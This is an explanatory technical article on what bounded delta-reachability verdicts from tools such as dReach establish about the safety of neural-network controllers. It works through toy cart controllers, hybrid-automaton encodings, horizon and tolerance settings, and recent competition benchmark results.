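# What bounded-horizon delta-reachability establishes about the safety of learned controllers

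## Learned controllers, physical models and the question of reachability

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. A thermostat, for example, reads a temperature and switches a boiler on or off. A learned controller does this with a trained function, usually a neural network, instead of a rule written by an engineer. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) names aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots among the safety-critical fields where such networks are already common.

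Nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will do in every situation, and testing covers only the situations that come up during the tests. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, therefore ask for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the machine, with the network in charge, has the property its builders want. Bounded delta-reachability analysis can produce such proofs. A program takes a model of the machine and its controller, a limit on how far ahead to look, and a small numerical tolerance called delta (δ). It then either proves that the model cannot reach a dangerous state within the limit, or finds that a version of the model with its conditions loosened by δ can reach one.

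Control engineers call the physical system the plant and describe it with differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes. The controller's output drives the plant, and the plant's new state is the controller's next input, so the two form a closed loop. Such a loop can be unsafe even if no single command is, because a small push in the wrong direction that is harmless once can do great harm when the loop repeats it for an hour.

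Most digital controllers read the plant's state at fixed intervals and keep their output constant between readings. Engineers call this sample-and-hold, or zero-order hold.

### Two controllers with one neuron each

A loop with a single variable is enough to work with. A cart on a rail has position x, and the controller sets its speed u directly, so the plant is x' = u (the prime marks the rate of change over time). Every 0.1 seconds the controller reads x and picks a new u. The cart starts somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1. Any position with |x| > 1 is unsafe; the rail ends there. The two candidates for the job are:

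- controller A: u = 0.8 − tanh(x)
- controller B: u = 0.5 − tanh(x)

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, passing through 0 at x = 0. Both formulas are neural networks in the ordinary sense. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) defines a network as a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by weights, adds an offset and applies a curve such as tanh, with a plain linear layer at the end. Controllers A and B each have one neuron, with input weight 1 and offset 0, and output weight −1 and offset 0.8 or 0.5.

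If the cart starts at x = 0.1 under controller A, the network computes 0.8 − tanh(0.1) = 0.700, and the cart moves at that speed for 0.1 seconds and arrives at 0.170. At the next reading, the network computes 0.8 − tanh(0.170) = 0.632, so the cart arrives at 0.233, and so on.

### From the loop to a hybrid automaton

The cart moves smoothly while its command changes in steps, and the standard model for this is the hybrid automaton. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) describes a run of a hybrid automaton as a sequence of flows and jumps. During a flow, the system stays in one discrete mode while its continuous variables follow a law such as a differential equation. A jump is instantaneous and may change the mode, the variables or both. The usual example is a bouncing ball, with one mode for falling and one for rising. When the ball hits the floor,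 a jump reverses its velocity and slightly reduces its speed.

The sampled cart needs only one mode. For controller A the automaton consists of the following parts:

- variables: the position x, the held command u, and a clock s that measures the time since the last reading
- flow: x' = u, u' = 0, s' = 1
- mode condition: s ≤ 0.1
- jump: when s = 0.1, the clock goes back to 0, u becomes 0.8 − tanh(x), and x keeps its value
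- initial set: x between −0.1 and 0.1, s = 0, u = 0.8 − tanh(x)
- unsafe set: |x| > 1

Controller B has the same automaton with 0.5 in place of 0.8. The line u' = 0 is the "hold" in sample-and-hold. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) likewise treats the held command as an extra state variable that does not change. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014) point out in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* that a jump condition fixes when the system may switch, and a mode condition fixes when it must. Here the two conditions together force a reading exactly every 0.1 seconds.

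Small changes to these lines make the model describe a different machine. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, model a car's cruise control as a repeating program: the controller picks an acceleration, a clock resets to zero, and the cars move for any time up to T. Because the controller can act again before T, a proof about their model also covers readings taken at irregular intervals, whereas a proof about the cart above covers only perfectly regular ones.

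A realistic network has far more than one neuron, and the model has to include its whole formula. One option is to put the formula into the jump, as above. Ivanov and colleagues instead use the fact that the sigmoid, a close relative of tanh, solves a quadratic differential equation. This lets them turn a network of L layers with N neurons each into a hybrid system with L + 1 modes and 2N variables. They then connect it to the plant's automaton to form a larger hybrid system, which existing tools can analyse.

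### Safety as non-reachability, and why exact answers fail

A state is reachable if some run of the automaton starts in the initial set, obeys the flows, jumps and mode conditions, and arrives at that state. The system is safe if no unsafe state is reachable. A single run that reaches an unsafe state refutes safety, but a proof must rule out such runs from every starting point. The cart has infinitely many starting points between −0.1 and 0.1, so simulations cannot prove safety without a further argument that covers the starting points between those simulated.

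No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether it can reach a given set. Henzinger and colleagues proved that this is true even for very simple automata. In a timed automaton, the only continuous variables are clocks that all run at rate 1, and reachability is decidable. Adding one stopwatch, a variable that either runs at rate 1 or stops and keeps its value, makes reachability undecidable. The automaton can then simulate a two-counter machine, a primitive computer that stores only two whole numbers but can carry out any computation. An algorithm for reachability would therefore also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which is impossible.

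They also found the border between the solvable and unsolvable cases. Their solvable class allows variables whose rates lie anywhere within fixed limits, such as the water level in a tank that falls by 2 to 4 centimetres a second. A variable must be given a new value whenever its rate limits change, and the automaton must never compare two variables with different limits. The stopwatch breaks the first requirement. Controlled machines routinely break it too, since a cart, for example, keeps its position when its speed changes.

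Undecidability is a property of a class of problems, and individual problems in an undecidable class may be easy. The cart problems are easy enough to solve with pencil and paper. The theorem rules out a tool that always returns a correct, exact answer for whatever model a user supplies.

Even within a bound, reachability is undecidable for simple classes of hybrid automata, according to earlier proofs that Gao and colleagues cite. For learned controllers, part of the difficulty is that tanh and the sigmoid contain exponentials. Algorithms can decide any statement about real numbers built from polynomials, but Ivanov and colleagues explain that it is an open question whether an algorithm can decide all statements with exponentials. The answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. The exact question of whether controller A's cart can pass 1 within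 two seconds involves exponentials in this way.

Practical tools therefore limit the horizon, by capping the number of jumps and the length of each flow, and tolerate a numerical error δ. Gao and colleagues proved that with both concessions the problem becomes decidable for a very wide range of nonlinear hybrid systems. Shmarov and Zuliani (2014) note in *ProbReach* that the tolerance can cause false alarms, where the loosened model reaches the unsafe region but the exact one does not.

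Other researchers prefer to keep the exact model. Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, describe a split in the field between methods that admit errors of size δ and deductive methods that stay exact but rely on undecidable steps or cover only restricted systems. Their logic needs no explicit δ or time limit because it admits only statements that survive sufficiently small disturbances. Its completeness theorem guarantees a proof whenever a system can reach a target despite such disturbances. Safety is the claim that a system cannot reach an unsafe state, so the theorem does not provide a general way to check safety.

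### What dReal and dReach do

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a logical formula with unknowns and determines whether any values of the unknowns make it true. For example, controller A can carry the cart off the rail between one reading and the next only if some values satisfy the formula "x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and y = x + 0.1 · (0.8 − tanh(x)), and y > 1". No values do, because y is at most about 0.17, and a solver would return "unsatisfiable". That answer covers every starting point in the interval at once, whereas a simulation covers only the starting points it is run from.

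dReal is an SMT solver for formulas over the real numbers. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013), in *dReal*, built it for nonlinear functions, including polynomials, trigonometric functions and exponentials, and it also accepts the solutions of differential equations. Its answers are "unsatisfiable", which is exact, or "δ-satisfiable", which means that the formula becomes true once its conditions are loosened by δ.

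dReach is the program that turns a hybrid automaton into formulas for dReal. As Kong, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *dReach*, describe it, the user writes a text file with the modes, flows, jumps, initial set and target set, and supplies a maximum number of jumps and a value of δ. dReach then unrolls the automaton. It writes out a formula to the effect that there is a starting state, a first flow of some duration, a jump, a second flow, and so on, ending in the target set. Inside dReal, one component handles the logical choices between modes, while interval methods narrow the ranges of the real unknowns until a range is either empty or small enough to accept. If the formulas for every permitted number of jumps are unsatisfiable, no run within the bounds reaches the target, and the verdict is "safe". Otherwise dReach returns "δ-unsafe" with a sample trajectory.

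In an example on the dReal project's page, the user asks whether a bouncing ball dropped from a height of at least 5 can be at 0.45 or higher while falling, after ten jumps and with δ = 0.1. dReal finds a starting height between 8.72 and 8.73 from which this happens after five bounces.

SMT solvers have trouble with large networks, which Li and colleagues attribute to the solvers' limited use of graphics processors and parallel computation. Newer verifiers use such hardware to propagate bounds through the network. Akinwande and colleagues, whose method works this way, still call scalability the central obstacle. Their method also keeps the bounded horizon, since they define a system as safe when, over a fixed number of steps T, every run visits a goal region and none enters the unsafe set.

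### Two seconds on the rail, and three meanings of "safe"

For the carts the two-second check needs no solver. Between readings each cart moves in a straight line, so it is enough to look at the readings. The rule that takes one reading to the next, x + 0.1 · (0.8 − tanh(x)) for A and likewise for B, always increases with x, so carts never overtake one another and the one that starts at 0.1 stays in front. Both controllers push upward throughout the two seconds, which means that the lower end of the rail plays no part. The front cart's position is then:

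| Time (s) | Controller A | Controller B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.389 | 0.265 |
| 1.0 | 0.571 | 0.365 |
| 1.5 | 0.695 | 0.428 |
| 2.0 | 0.783 | 0.469 |

From every permitted start, both controllers keep the cart well inside the safe interval for two seconds. This does not show that either is safe after that, because at two seconds A is still commanding a speed of 0.146 and B a speed of 0.063, both towards the end of the rail.

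The answer depends on what "safe" means. Teuber and colleagues group methods for verifying neural controllers by strategy, and each strategy supports a different safety claim.

One is a claim about the network alone. For example, the outputs of A and B stay between −1.6 and 1.6 for every reading between −1 and 1. Such open-loop properties are the easiest to prove for large networks, and they can be useful. This one implies that the cart moves at most 0.16 between readings. But it holds whatever machine the network is connected to, so it is not enough to show where the machine goes. Teuber and colleagues derive lasting safety from a check on the network alone, but only after a separate proof about the physical system establishes which commands are acceptable in which states.

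A claim about the closed loop over a bounded horizon covers the plant as well as the controller. The table above contains such a claim, and a "safe" verdict from dReach is another. Teuber and colleagues note that the horizons in this line of work last seconds rather than minutes or hours.

Most people take "safe" to mean that the loop is safe for all time. A cruise control, in Teuber and colleagues' example, has to be safe regardless of the length of the trip. Ivanov and colleagues also pose their closed-loop problem for every time t ≥ 0, although dReach, one of the tools they propose for solving it, checks only within its bounds. Extending a result from two seconds to every t ≥ 0 takes a further argument about the loop, and for one of the two carts no such argument exists.

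## What a safe verdict for k jumps and time bound M covers

At two seconds, controller A is still pushing its cart towards the end of the rail. Whether dReach finds the danger depends on how far ahead it searches, which the user limits with two numbers: k, the maximum number of jumps, and M, the maximum duration of any single flow. Neither number is the length of safe running in seconds, and working that out from k and M takes some care.

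Suppose for now that the solver is exact, since the tolerance δ loosens only the δ-unsafe answer.

### The definition and its formula

Gao and colleagues consider a hybrid automaton whose continuous variables range over a bounded region X. Given a whole number k and a time M, the (k, M)-bounded reachability problem is to decide whether some run of the automaton enters a given set of unsafe states after at most k jumps, with each flow lasting at most M. A run with k jumps has k + 1 flows, one before the first jump and one after each jump.

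dReach turns this question into formulas. Write a_i for the state at the start of flow i, b_i for the state at its end and t_i for its duration, with i counting from 0. If the automaton has only one mode, the formula for k jumps is true when there are states a₀, b₀, …, a_k, b_k in X and durations t₀, …, t_k between 0 and M such that:

- a₀ is an initial state
- for every i from 0 to k, the flow leads from a_i to b_i in time t_i
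- the mode condition holds at every moment of every flow
- for every i from 0 to k − 1, a jump leads from b_i to a_(i+1)
- b_k is unsafe

For automata with several modes, the formula also contains a yes-or-no variable for each mode at each step. Extra clauses make exactly one mode active at a time and tie each jump to the flow of the mode it enters.

A state of the sampled cart is written (x, u, s). With controller A, k = 1 and M = 2, a cart that starts at 0.1 has first state a₀ = (0.1, 0.700, 0). The jump condition s = 0.1 fixes t₀ at 0.1, so b₀ is (0.170, 0.700, 0.1), and the jump produces a₁ = (0.170, 0.632, 0). Only t₁ is still free, and b₁ is (0.170 + 0.632 · t₁, 0.632, t₁). This state is unsafe only if t₁ exceeds about 1.31. M would allow that, but the mode condition s ≤ 0.1 does not. All the other carts are further back, so the formula is false and no cart leaves the rail in its second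 flow.

Only the end of the last flow, b_k, has to be unsafe. This covers the whole flow, because t_k can take any value that M and the mode condition allow, so b_k can be any point along it. A refutation therefore rules out accidents between readings as well as at them.

### Every depth up to k

The formula describes runs with exactly k jumps. For the sampled cart, the formula for k = 20 covers only the interval from 2.0 to 2.1 seconds, so refuting it alone would not show that the cart was safe at 1.5 seconds.

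A worse controller might let the cart slide past 1 in the flow after the tenth jump and pull it back in the flow after the eleventh. The formulas for k = 10 and k = 11 would then be true, and the one for k = 12 false. A run can also get stuck, for instance if a modelling error leaves it in a state from which no jump is possible. The formulas for all larger k are then false simply because no run is that long.

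The decision procedure of Gao and colleagues returns "safe" only after it refutes k + 1 formulas, one for each depth from 0 to k.

dReach users may skip the lower depths by mistake when they set the command-line options. The manual on the dReal project's page describes -k as an upper bound on the unrolling, and its bouncing-ball example sets both -k and a second option, -l, to 10. If -l is the matching lower bound, as the letter suggests, that command checks only depth 10. This is harmless in the example, where the user is looking for a run that reaches a target. In a safety check, an "unsatisfiable" result from the same settings would leave depths 0 to 9 unexamined.

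### From jumps to seconds

M caps each flow separately. A safe verdict therefore covers at most (k + 1) · M of running time, and often far less.

Other bounded tools also limit the number of jumps and the time spent in each mode. Kundu, Sarkar and Ray (2025), in *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems*, bound the number of discrete transitions and the "local time horizon", which is the time their algorithm searches within one mode. STLmc is a tool that checks hybrid systems against formulas about signals over time. According to its manual page, *Command Line Options*, its "time horizon" is the maximum duration of a single mode. In most work on neural controllers, the same phrase means total running time, so a reader has to check which meaning a result uses. STLmc's limit on the number of steps counts mode changes and also the moments when part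 of the checked property changes from true to false or back.

With controller A, k = 46 and M = 10, a safe verdict covers 4.7 seconds, because the mode condition ends each of the 47 flows after 0.1 seconds. Raising M above 10 does not extend this. Setting M too low shortens the coverage. With M = 0.05, no flow can last until the next reading, so the cart never makes its first jump and every formula from k = 1 onwards is false. The verdict is then "safe" even for k = 1,000,000, but it covers only the first 0.05 seconds.

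If M is at least the sampling period p, k jumps of a sampled controller cover (k + 1) · p of operating time. With a reading every 0.1 seconds, covering an hour requires k = 35,999.

This conversion assumes that readings are the only jumps. Suppose two carts run on separate rails, each with its own controller and 0.1-second clock. In the composition of automata that Kundu and colleagues use, components jump one at a time unless their jumps share a synchronising label. Without such a label, each round of readings uses two jumps, with a flow of zero duration in between, and k = 46 covers 2.4 seconds instead of 4.7. The encoding of the network can also add jumps. Ivanov and colleagues translate a network of L layers into L + 1 modes, so one pass through the network should take at least L + 1 jumps, counting the return to the plant. For two layers that is at least three jumps per reading, and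 k = 46 allows at most 15 readings, about 1.6 seconds.

Jumps triggered by events can use up k in very little time. In the bouncing-ball automaton of Gao and colleagues, every bounce takes two jumps, one at the floor and one at the top. Their ball has air drag, but without drag, a ball that falls from 10 metres and keeps half its speed at each bounce first hits the floor after 1.43 seconds. The flight after the first bounce also lasts 1.43 seconds, and each later flight lasts half as long as the one before.

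| k | Time covered (s) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 4.20 |
| 20 | 4.283 |
| any k | less than 4.286 |

Increasing k from 10 jumps to 20 extends the time covered by less than a tenth of a second, and no value of k extends it past 4.286 seconds, by which time the ball in the model has bounced infinitely many times. A real ball comes to rest, but the model has no resting state, so a safe verdict for it doesn't cover what happens at five seconds. A learned controller for a walking robot could have a mild version of this problem whenever a foot chatters on the ground.

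### Controller A at 46 jumps and at 47

Controller A's only jumps are readings, so its case is simple. The next table follows the front cart, which starts at 0.1, beyond the first two seconds.

| Largest k checked | Time covered (s) | Position at that time | Command at that reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | 2.0 | 0.783 | 0.146 |
| 29 | 3.0 | 0.897 | 0.085 |
| 39 | 4.0 | 0.966 | 0.053 |
| 44 | 4.5 | 0.991 | 0.042 |
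| 46 | 4.7 | 0.99896 | 0.039 |
| 47 | 4.8 | 1.00284 | 0.037 |

The cart keeps slowing down because the command shrinks as tanh(x) rises towards 0.8. It would stop only at about x = 1.099, where tanh(x) equals 0.8, but the rail ends at x = 1. At the 4.7-second reading, the cart is about 0.001 units short of the end, and it passes the end about 0.027 seconds later.

The verdict for controller A is "safe" for every k up to 46 and changes at k = 47. The formula for 47 jumps is true when x starts at 0.1, the first 47 flows each last exactly 0.1 seconds, and the last flow lasts between 0.027 and 0.1 seconds.

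Controllers A and B both get the verdict "safe" at k = 46, although A's cart is about to run off the rail and B's never will. Checking one more jump would reveal A's failure, but whoever chooses k cannot know in advance that 46 is too small.

### Conditions behind the verdict

The definition requires every state in the formula to lie in the region X, so the solver never examines a run that leaves X. This restriction keeps the domain bounded, which the decidability proof in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) requires because it evaluates the formula at every point of a finite grid over the domain.

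A careless choice of X can make a safe verdict worthless. The rail runs from −1 to 1, so a modeller might well declare x with that range. X then contains no unsafe state, so every formula is false and the check returns safe for controller A at every k.

Declaring too narrow a range for the command can cause the same trouble, and the mistake is harder to see. Suppose the modeller notes that the commands in the first seconds lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and, to leave some margin, declares u as a variable between 0.05 and 1. At the 42nd reading, the front cart's next command is 0.048, which is outside the range, so the run drops out of the analysis at x = 0.977. Every other cart drops out in the same way before it reaches the end of the rail, so controller A is again "safe" for all k.

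The remedy is to make X larger than the safe region in every variable and to count the edge of X as unsafe. A run that reaches the edge then produces an alarm instead of being left out of the analysis. A range from −0.2 to 1.8 is always wide enough for controller A's command, because tanh stays between −1 and 1.

A mode condition must hold throughout a flow, and the formula expresses this with a clause that covers every moment from 0 to t_i. The clause works as intended if the starting state fully determines the flow. But with an unpredictable wind on the rail, many flows can leave the same state, and the clause then requires the mode condition to hold for all of them.

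Suppose a mode has the condition x ≤ 0.9, the cart starts a flow at 0.8 with command 0.5, and gusts can add or subtract a speed of up to 1. After 0.1 seconds the cart is between 0.75 and 0.95. In still air it is at 0.85, which satisfies the condition, so the run should continue to the next reading. But the formula rejects the whole flow because a gust could have carried the cart to 0.95. It therefore also excludes everything that could have followed the still-air flow, including any unsafe state.

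Gao and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. They require mode conditions to be "strictly imposed", meaning that for any starting state and any time, the states the flow can have reached by then either all satisfy the condition or all violate it. Their decidability theorem covers only automata that meet this requirement. Without it, the formula would have to express that the condition holds along some single trajectory, and they conjecture that in general no first-order formula can do this. They add that earlier work made the assumption without stating it.

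The sampled cart passes the test even with wind, because its mode condition, s ≤ 0.1, depends only on the clock, which the wind does not affect. In a model with disturbances, a mode condition on position or speed needs checking.

Finally, the verdict holds only for the stated initial set. The bound of 46 jumps for controller A comes from the cart that starts at 0.1. The cart that starts at −0.1 passes the end of the rail a quarter of a second later, after 49 jumps. If the initial set included only starts between −0.1 and 0, the verdict would still be "safe" at k = 47. A cart that started at 0.5 would pass 1 in a little under four seconds. The verdict also does not apply to a real cart that somebody pushes before switching the controller on.

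### Horizons reached in practice

Gao and colleagues tested dReach in 2014 on models of atrial fibrillation, prostate cancer treatment, an electronic oscillator, a quadcopter and a bouncing ball with drag. None of the models contains a learned controller, and the component most similar to a neuron is a sigmoid in the heart-cell equations.

Their results table has 19 entries. The deepest unrolling is 23 jumps, for a heart model with eight modes, and it took 135 seconds to find a run that reaches the target. Safety claims depend on refutations, and the table has six, five at a depth of 3 jumps and one, for the oscillator, at 11. For a controller that reads its sensors every 0.1 seconds, 11 jumps cover 1.2 seconds and 23 cover 2.4.

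These numbers are old and are a poor guide to how deep dReach could go on the cart, whose flows are straight lines. Even within the table, depth predicts running time poorly. The 11-jump refutation took about one second, while a cancer model with two jumps took almost six minutes. But the formula grows with every jump, from 101 variables at depth 7 to 293 at depth 23 in the heart model, and Gao and colleagues note that the worst-case running time is exponential in all the input parameters.

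For learned controllers, the best regular source of results is ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verification tools with a category for neural network control systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's results for four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on 12 benchmarks. dReach is not among them. The four tools compute enclosures, which are sets that contain every reachable state, and compare them with the safe or target region. Their "verified" verdict is still bounded, and the bound is the total time the system runs. Ten of the benchmarks are listed here by time horizon.

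| System | Horizon (s) | Control period (s) | Control periods | Outcome for the full initial set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single pendulum | 1 | 0.05 | 20 | proof |
| Airplane | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | counterexample |
| Attitude control | 3 | 0.1 | 30 | proof |
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 | 0.1 | 50 | proof |
| Quadrotor | 5 | 0.1 | 50 | proof |
| Robot navigation | 6 | 0.2 | 30 | proof |
| Unicycle | 10 | 0.2 | 50 | proof |
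| Pole balanced on a cart | 10 | 0.02 | 500 | none |
| Cart with rotating arm | 20 | 1 | 20 | proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | 1 | 40 | none |

"Proof" means that at least one tool verified the benchmark with a sample-and-hold controller. The other two benchmarks are a double pendulum, with a horizon of 0.4 seconds for one controller and 1 second for the other, and an aircraft collision avoidance system, with a horizon of ten one-second steps.

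No proof for a full initial set goes beyond 50 control periods or 20 seconds. The number of control periods seems to matter more than the seconds. The balanced pole has to be checked for only 10 seconds, but that means 500 passes through the network, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high frequency of control steps makes the enclosures too loose for most tools. Spacecraft docking has 40 periods and simple dynamics but still no proof, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its nonlinear speed limit. CORA's enclosure grows uncontrollably over the 40 seconds, while the simulated runs look stable.

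Running time varies widely between tools. CORA needed 33 seconds for the quadrotor's five seconds of flight, whereas CROWN-Reach cut the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. Training can also shorten verification. CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a navigation controller trained with whole sets of states and 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained one. All the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

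These results also depend on the conditions behind each verdict, especially the initial set. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor for starting positions and velocities within 0.4 of zero, and succeeded only for those within 0.004. The smaller set has a hundredth of the width in each of six variables, or a trillionth of the volume. CORA's proof for the balanced pole covers 40% of the intended width in each of four variables, which is under 3% of the volume.

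The verdict on the collision avoidance benchmark depends on which accelerations the model lets the pilot choose. After each advisory the pilot may choose between several, and the tools simplify this by always taking the middle one or always taking the worst. For one starting climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach both prove safety with the middle choice and find a near collision with the worst. A user who saw only the "verified" result would not learn that a pilot choosing an allowed acceleration can still get too close to the other aircraft.

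Timing assumptions can also reverse a verdict. immrax cannot model sample-and-hold, so it treats the network as reacting continuously. For the single pendulum, it finds a run that misses the required region, while the other three tools have a proof. JuliaReach makes a smaller change to the unicycle model by treating the bounded error in the acceleration as an unknown constant. Its proof therefore does not cover an error that varies during the run.

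Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of verified, falsified and unresolved cases is essentially the same as in 2025. The main progress was in speed, with JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14.

Controller A runs off the rail after 4.73 seconds, so a check of 50 periods of 0.1 seconds, as in the cruise control benchmark, would have caught it. A check of 30 periods, as in the attitude benchmark, would have returned "safe". But the longer check catches the failure only by luck. With an offset of 0.77 instead of 0.8, the cart still runs off the rail, but after about 7.8 seconds, and the five-second check returns "safe".

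## What the tolerance δ adds to a bounded verdict

The switch from "safe" at 46 jumps to "unsafe" at 47 for controller A assumes an exact solver. dReal uses a tolerance δ, which users can set and which defaults to 0.001, according to the dReal project's page. The tolerance guarantees that the analysis ends with an answer. It changes the meaning of "unsafe" but not of "safe", although some users read a safety margin into "safe".

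### Weakening a formula and a model

Weakening a formula by δ means writing each numerical condition as a comparison with zero and replacing the zero with −δ. The condition x > 1 is the same as x − 1 > 0. With δ = 0.01, it becomes x − 1 > −0.01, or x > 0.99. An equation such as x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ 0.01. Every solution of the original formula also solves the weakened one, which may have more solutions.

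Gao and colleagues weaken a hybrid automaton by doing this to every condition in its description. In their bouncing-ball example, the weakened ball may bounce anywhere within δ of the floor, and its speed after the bounce may be off by δ. For the sampled cart and δ = 0.01, the weakened automaton allows the following:

- the cart starts anywhere between −0.11 and 0.11
- during each flow, the position may differ by up to 0.01 from the exact solution
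- at each jump, the position may shift by up to 0.01, although the exact model keeps it fixed
- the new command may be off by up to 0.01
- the clock conditions may be off by up to 0.01 seconds each

The unsafe region also grows and now begins at 0.99. Every run of the exact automaton is also a run of the weakened one, so the exact automaton is safe if the weakened one is, but the converse does not hold.

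### An answer in every case, and its cost

Gao and colleagues proved that for every positive δ there is an algorithm that always stops with a correct verdict on (k, M)-bounded reachability, provided that the region X is bounded and the mode conditions are strictly imposed. "Safe" means that the exact automaton cannot reach the unsafe set within the bound. "δ-unsafe" means that the weakened automaton can reach the weakened unsafe set within the bound, so the exact automaton may or may not be able to reach the original unsafe set.

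The proof in Gao and colleagues' paper on satisfiability shows where δ helps. Suppose the formula is a list of conditions of the form f = 0, and δ = 0.01. The functions f vary smoothly enough that the algorithm can lay a grid over the domain so that every point has a nearby grid point where each f differs by at most 0.0025. It computes every f at every grid point, with an error below 0.00125. If all the computed values at some grid point are less than 0.005 from zero, the true values are less than 0.01 from zero, so the weakened formula has a solution. Otherwise, at each grid point, at least one f is at least 0.00375 from zero. That f is at least 0.00125 from zero at all the points nearby, so the exact formula has no solution. Without δ the method would fail, because no approximate value can show that f is exactly zero.

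Such a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the complexity results suggest that no method avoids such growth in the worst case. For formulas with polynomials, exponentials and sines, Gao and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem. If the formula contains solutions of differential equations, the problem can be PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

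The range of complexity is the same for hybrid automata. Polynomial automata without mode conditions are the easiest case, and automata with general differential equations are the hardest. Mode conditions add a level of difficulty because they must hold at every moment of a flow. A learned controller complicates this because the NP result assumes a fixed limit on how deeply functions nest, and each network layer adds another nested tanh.

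### Three carts with δ = 0.01

The weakened cart can gain 0.01 at each jump and another 0.01 during each flow, for a total of 2δ = 0.02 per reading. These errors can add up instead of averaging out, because the solver searches for any run that reaches the unsafe region, including runs where every error pushes the cart the same way. The calculation below counts only this slack in the position.

With controller A, one round moves the weakened cart by up to 0.1 · (0.8 − tanh(x)) + 0.02 = 0.1 · (1 − tanh(x)), which is always positive, so the cart never comes to rest. With controller B, the maximum is 0.1 · (0.7 − tanh(x)), and the cart settles where tanh(x) = 0.7, at x = 0.867.

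A third controller, u = tanh(1) − tanh(x), has an offset of about 0.7616 and lies on the borderline. In the exact model, its command is positive while x is below 1 and shrinks to zero as x approaches 1, so the cart creeps towards the end of the rail forever and never crosses it.

| Controller | Exact position after 1.9 s (18 jumps) | Weakened position after 1.9 s | Exact model in the long run | Weakened model in the long run |
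| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.767 | 0.994 | passes 1 after 47 jumps | passes 0.99 after 18 jumps |
| B | 0.462 | 0.661 | settles at 0.549 | settles at 0.867 |
| Borderline | 0.726 | 0.949 | approaches 1, never crosses | passes 0.99 after 20 jumps |

The slack in the command adds at most 0.001 per reading. It leaves A's 18 jumps unchanged and moves B's resting point to 0.887.

A smaller δ delays the alarm for the borderline controller but never removes it. The weakened cart reaches the weakened unsafe region after about 60 jumps for δ = 0.001 and about 110 for δ = 0.0001, so each tenfold cut in δ delays the alarm by around 50 jumps, or five seconds.

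If an engineer rounds the offset to 0.7616, six millionths above tanh(1), the cart passes 1 after roughly 245 jumps and settles at 1.000014, so it is unsafe. At k = 300, dReach can correctly answer "δ-unsafe" for both this controller and the exact borderline one. To guarantee a "safe" verdict for the exact controller at that depth, δ would have to be about 0.00000002.

### Where both answers are correct

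When the exact model is safe and the weakened one is not, "safe" and "δ-unsafe" are both true, and the definition in Gao and colleagues' paper on satisfiability allows the solver to return either. For controller A with δ = 0.01, this is the case at every k from 18 to 46. Below 18 only "safe" is correct, and from 47 on only "δ-unsafe" is.

A safe verdict therefore does not guarantee a safety margin of δ. At k = 46 and δ = 0.01, dReach may report controller A safe even though the cart ends up only 0.001 from the end of the rail, a tenth of δ. It may also report the borderline controller safe at any depth, even though that controller's cart comes arbitrarily close to the end.

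The role of δ is easy to misunderstand because δ appears in the method's name and in the settings of every run. *Formal Feature Interpretation of Hybrid Systems* (2017), which uses dReach to study features of hybrid models, mentions "δ perturbations" when it states the guarantee that a goal is unreachable. A reader could wrongly take this to mean that the goal stays unreachable when every condition shifts by δ. The paper also defines a δ-true formula as one that "remains true" under perturbations of size δ, but a δ-true formula only has to become true when its conditions are weakened.

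The misreading has some basis in the grid algorithm, which leaves a margin of δ/8 in each refuted condition when it finds no solution. But the theorem doesn't require this margin, and dReal doesn't search on a grid. Its interval method discards a box of values as soon as it can show that some condition fails everywhere in the box, however small the margin.

In *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012), Gao, Avigad and Clarke call a formula δ-robust if weakening it by δ does not change whether it is true. For δ-robust formulas, only one answer is correct. Some formulas are not robust for any δ, so both answers are allowed however small δ is. *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers* (2013) makes this point about a closely related form of the theorem. A cart that starts at exactly x = 1 under the borderline controller gives an example. Its command is zero,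 so it stays at 1 and never satisfies x > 1, but it satisfies x > 1 − δ from the start for every positive δ.

Writing the unsafe region as x ≥ 1 would make this cart unsafe. Roohi, Prabhakar and Viswanathan (2018), in *Relating Syntactic and Semantic Perturbations of Hybrid Automata*, prove that the choice between strict and non-strict inequalities matters in general. If all the constraints use non-strict inequalities (≤ and ≥) and the automaton is safe within the bound, dReach will eventually prove it safe as long as the user keeps reducing δ, though this may take a long time. For controller A at k = 46, "safe" becomes the only correct answer once δ falls to about 0.00002, a fiftieth of the default.

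### Putting a margin into the model

A user who wants a margin can write it into the exact model, most simply by enlarging the unsafe region. If the region is |x| > 0.95 instead of |x| > 1, a safe verdict guarantees that the cart stays at least 0.05 from either end of the rail. Controller A then passes only up to k = 36.

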